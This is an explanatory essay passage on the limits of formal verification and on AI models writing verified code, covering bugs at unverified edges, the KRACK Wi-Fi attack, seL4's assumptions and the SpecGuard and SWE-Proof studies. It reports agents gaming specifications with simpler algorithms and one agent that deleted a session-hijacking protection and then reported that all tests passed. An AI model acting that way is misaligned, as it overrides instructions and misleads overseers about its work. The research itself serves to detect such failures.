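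### Unverified code at the edges

Eleven of the bugs Fonseca and colleagues found were in the layer that connects the verified code to the network and disk, or in the libraries and runtime that this layer depends on. Verdi, for example, used line breaks to separate commands but didn't escape line breaks in the values clients sent, so a client could hide a second command inside a value. Verdi also erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps would lose data.

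The other three bugs were in the verification tools. If the underlying prover crashed, IronFleet's build tool reported every program as verified, even an obviously incorrect one. The prover that came with IronFleet did crash, because its package contained incompatible libraries. Testing the build tool on a program it should reject would have revealed the problem.

Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the verified protocols of three research prototypes, although protocols are notoriously hard to get right. When they sampled a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems, they found 12 protocol bugs. Proof seems to have worked very well for the parts it covered, though three prototypes are a small sample.

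kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a similar result from fuzzing a verified version of zlib. An extract on jmason.ie (2026) reports 105 million runs without a single memory error in the application code. The fuzzing did find two bugs elsewhere. One let an attacker make the program unavailable, which no specification ruled out. The other was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the unverified C++ code that the compiled program relies on.

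### KRACK and the handshake with a security proof

A proof can also depend on a model of the world that omits something important. Vanhoef, in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, describes an attack on Wi-Fi that he and Frank Piessens revealed in 2017, known as KRACK. It exploits the "handshake", a series of four messages in which a phone and a router agree on a new encryption key:

1. When the phone receives the third message, it sends the fourth, installs the key and starts encrypting data.
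2. It encrypts each packet with the key and a counter, which goes up by one each time so that no combination repeats.
3. If the fourth message gets lost, the router sends the third one again. The phone then reinstalls the same key and resets the counter.
4. An attacker positioned between the two can block the fourth message to make this happen.

The phone then encrypts new packets with combinations it has already used. In the usual form of Wi-Fi encryption, each combination produces a stream of random-looking bits that hides the packet. If two packets share a stream, an attacker who knows the contents of one can work out the other.

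In 2005, researchers published a proof that the handshake keeps the key secret and lets the phone and the router confirm each other's identity. Both properties hold during the attack, because the attacker never learns the key. But the proof didn't model when a device installs the key, so it didn't cover what happens if a device installs the key twice.

Windows and Apple's iOS 10 were not vulnerable to this version of the attack because they violated the Wi-Fi standard by ignoring the repeated third message. They would have failed a test of whether devices followed the standard, even though they were safer than the devices that followed it.

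*Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability*, by the formal verification company Galois, argues that the proofs were intentionally limited in scope and that each is only part of a larger security case. It says researchers invite misunderstanding with claims such as "we have proved this protocol secure". A later, more detailed model of the protocol does include key reinstallation, and researchers have used it to prove that certain countermeasures stop the attack.

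### What seL4's proofs assume

seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer's memory and keeps applications apart. Its developers publish a list of what their proofs assume. The proofs extend from a high-level specification to the binary code that the processor runs. They cover the absence of information leaks, a requirement related to noninterference, and rule out whole classes of common errors, such as buffer overflows.

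According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proofs assume that the hardware works as the model predicts, that nobody has tampered with it, and that the kernel manages the processor's caches correctly. They also make assumptions about the start-up code, some handwritten low-level code, and devices' direct access to memory. The proofs no longer assume a correct compiler, at least at moderate optimisation levels, because an automatic tool checks the compiler's output.

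The developers also acknowledge that users may expect behaviour that the seL4 proofs don't cover. Knowing these limits, testers can spend less time on the verified code and more on the hardware, the start-up code and those expectations.

### How well do AI models write verified programs?

Writing proofs by hand has been too laborious for most software. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura (2026) argues that AI is making proof practical, so people can shift their effort to defining what "correct" means.

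In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues gave AI models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs that they met those specifications. Models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for the language Rust) and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus find many proof steps automatically, whereas Lean needs more of the proof written out. On an older benchmark, which asks models to fill in missing parts of Dafny proofs, the success rate rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the 96% combines the successes of several models, and the best single model reached about 89%.

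Newer models do better in Lean. In *WybeCoder* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 settled 74.1% of the tasks in Verina, a Lean benchmark, counting both proofs and disproofs. Whole projects are harder. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 43 multi-file Lean projects with a total of 2,705 specifications, and 90 minutes to write the code and proofs for each project. GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8, partly because it was often still writing proofs when time ran out.

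Ye and colleagues describe five cases in which an agent met every specification by replacing an algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one that was easier to prove correct. If the project's owner cared about speed, the specifications left out part of the intent.

AI-written proofs can also help find faults in existing software. Syme (2026) reports in *Lean Squad* that agents produced over 1,200 machine-checked theorems about three real codebases with almost no human work, and found bugs in a drone autopilot.

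### When the agent writes the specification

Most of these benchmarks give the agent a specification, but in everyday programming somebody has to write one first. An agent that writes its own specification can make the proof meaningless.

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used a published method to have Claude Opus 4.7 solve simple programming problems in Dafny. On one benchmark, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no `ensures` line, which states what must be true of a program's result. Dafny had therefore checked such things as whether these programs always finish, but not whether their answers are right. The example in the method's prompt had no `ensures` line either, so the model was following its instructions. *Path2Spec* (2026) reports that many of the verified specifications from another tool, SpecGen, were similarly empty.

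Vempaty and colleagues also tried their own system, which requires a specification for every component. Of the verified programs, 11.5% on one set of problems and 14.8% on another still failed hidden tests. If those tests were right, they caught mistakes that the proofs missed.

A partial specification can still be useful. Lahiri reports that AI-written requirements caught one in eight of the real bugs in a collection of Java projects.

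In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) wrote formal specifications for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. One task concerns Matplotlib, which sometimes cut off part of a plot because it miscalculated the plot's boundaries. The specification requires every point to lie inside a rectangle and at least one point to touch each side. Without the second requirement, a program could satisfy the specification by always returning an enormous rectangle, much as the sorting function returned an empty list.

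Claude Opus 4.8 passed the benchmark's tests on 85.0% of the tasks without a specification, and on about 95% when it received the correct one. Its pass rate did not consistently improve when it wrote its own specification. In a separate test of this skill, AI auditors accepted only 56% of the model's specifications. The most common fault was leaving out part of the behaviour the issue required.

The formal language explains only part of the improvement to 95%. The agent that prepared the correct specifications had seen the original fix and the hidden tests. Telling Claude only which functions and files to change raised its score to 88.2%. Some of the remaining gain may come from requirements that the issue left out, although the researchers tried to keep the specifications from revealing the fix.

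The proofs also don't apply directly to the Python code in these projects. The researchers rewrote each fix in a language a verifier could handle and replaced the surrounding functions with assumptions about what they do. They then tested the rewritten fix against the real code on at least 100,000 generated inputs, so the guarantee still depends partly on testing.

### SpecGuard: proving that a task contradicts its tests

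Proof can also reveal tests that contradict a task's description, like those in ImpossibleBench.

Biyani and Dvijotham (2026), in *SpecGuard*, describe a system that looks for such contradictions before an agent starts work:

1. An AI agent reads the description and the code, but not the tests, and writes a specification in Lean.
2. Another agent translates the tests into Lean without judging or correcting them.
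3. A third agent matches each test to the specification, and Lean checks whether any program could satisfy both.

Biyani and Dvijotham tried this on 349 SWE-bench tasks whose tests they had altered. In one task, an agent had deleted a protection against session hijacking, despite instructions to keep it, and reported that all the tests passed. Claude Fable 5 detected the most contradictions (72.8%), while GPT-5.6 Sol proved the most (51.1%).

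With GPT-5.6 Sol, SpecGuard wrongly cleared 8.1% of the altered tasks, compared with 39.8% when the same model directly judged whether each task was contradictory. Part of this difference arises because SpecGuard reached no verdict on 34.9% of the tasks, whereas the model always gave one when judging directly. SpecGuard also raised false alarms on more of the unaltered tasks (6.0% versus 2.3%).

A certificate from SpecGuard proves that the Lean translations of the description and the tests contradict each other, but not that the translations match the originals. The researchers inspected 60 certified cases and judged 52 faithful, two weak and six spurious. They also tested SpecGuard on 22 real contradictions from GitHub projects. It detected nine and proved eight of those, wrongly cleared one task, and reached no verdict on the other twelve.

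### Why mathematics is easier to certify

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model (Understanding AI newsletter, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, too long for anyone to read carefully. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its mathematical library, certified it the next day after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

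A computer could certify such a long proof because mathematicians already agreed on what the proof had to show. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, fits in one sentence: apart from some well-understood exceptions, all the zeros of a particular function lie on one line. However long the proof is, someone who trusts the checker needs to examine only that statement and the definitions behind it.

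Proof-checking software such as Lean can also have faults. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a nonsensical proof, only a few lines long, that Lean appeared to accept. The proof exploited a mismatch between Lean's mathematical definition of a text operation and the compiled version. Lean's *kernel*, the small core that checks proofs, was not at fault, and Lean listed an extra assumption about the compiler that would have alerted a careful reader. The Lean team has fixed the mismatch. Checking a proof with several independently written kernels also makes it less likely that a bug in one of them will let a false proof through.

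Some software has requirements almost as clear as a theorem, such as sorting a list or multiplying large numbers. The invoice function might seem to belong in this group. One rule could be that the function returns a PDF only if the invoice belongs to the user, but a function that always returned "not found" would satisfy it. A second rule, that customers always get their own invoices when they ask, would exclude that function. The agent's original function could not be proved to meet both rules, so attempting the proof would have revealed what Ben could do.

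But the shop still has to decide what happens when Ana's bookkeeper asks for an invoice, or when someone requests ten thousand invoices in a row. It may change these rules next year, and the proof would then be about the wrong rules. The shop's AI support agent is even further from having a formal specification.
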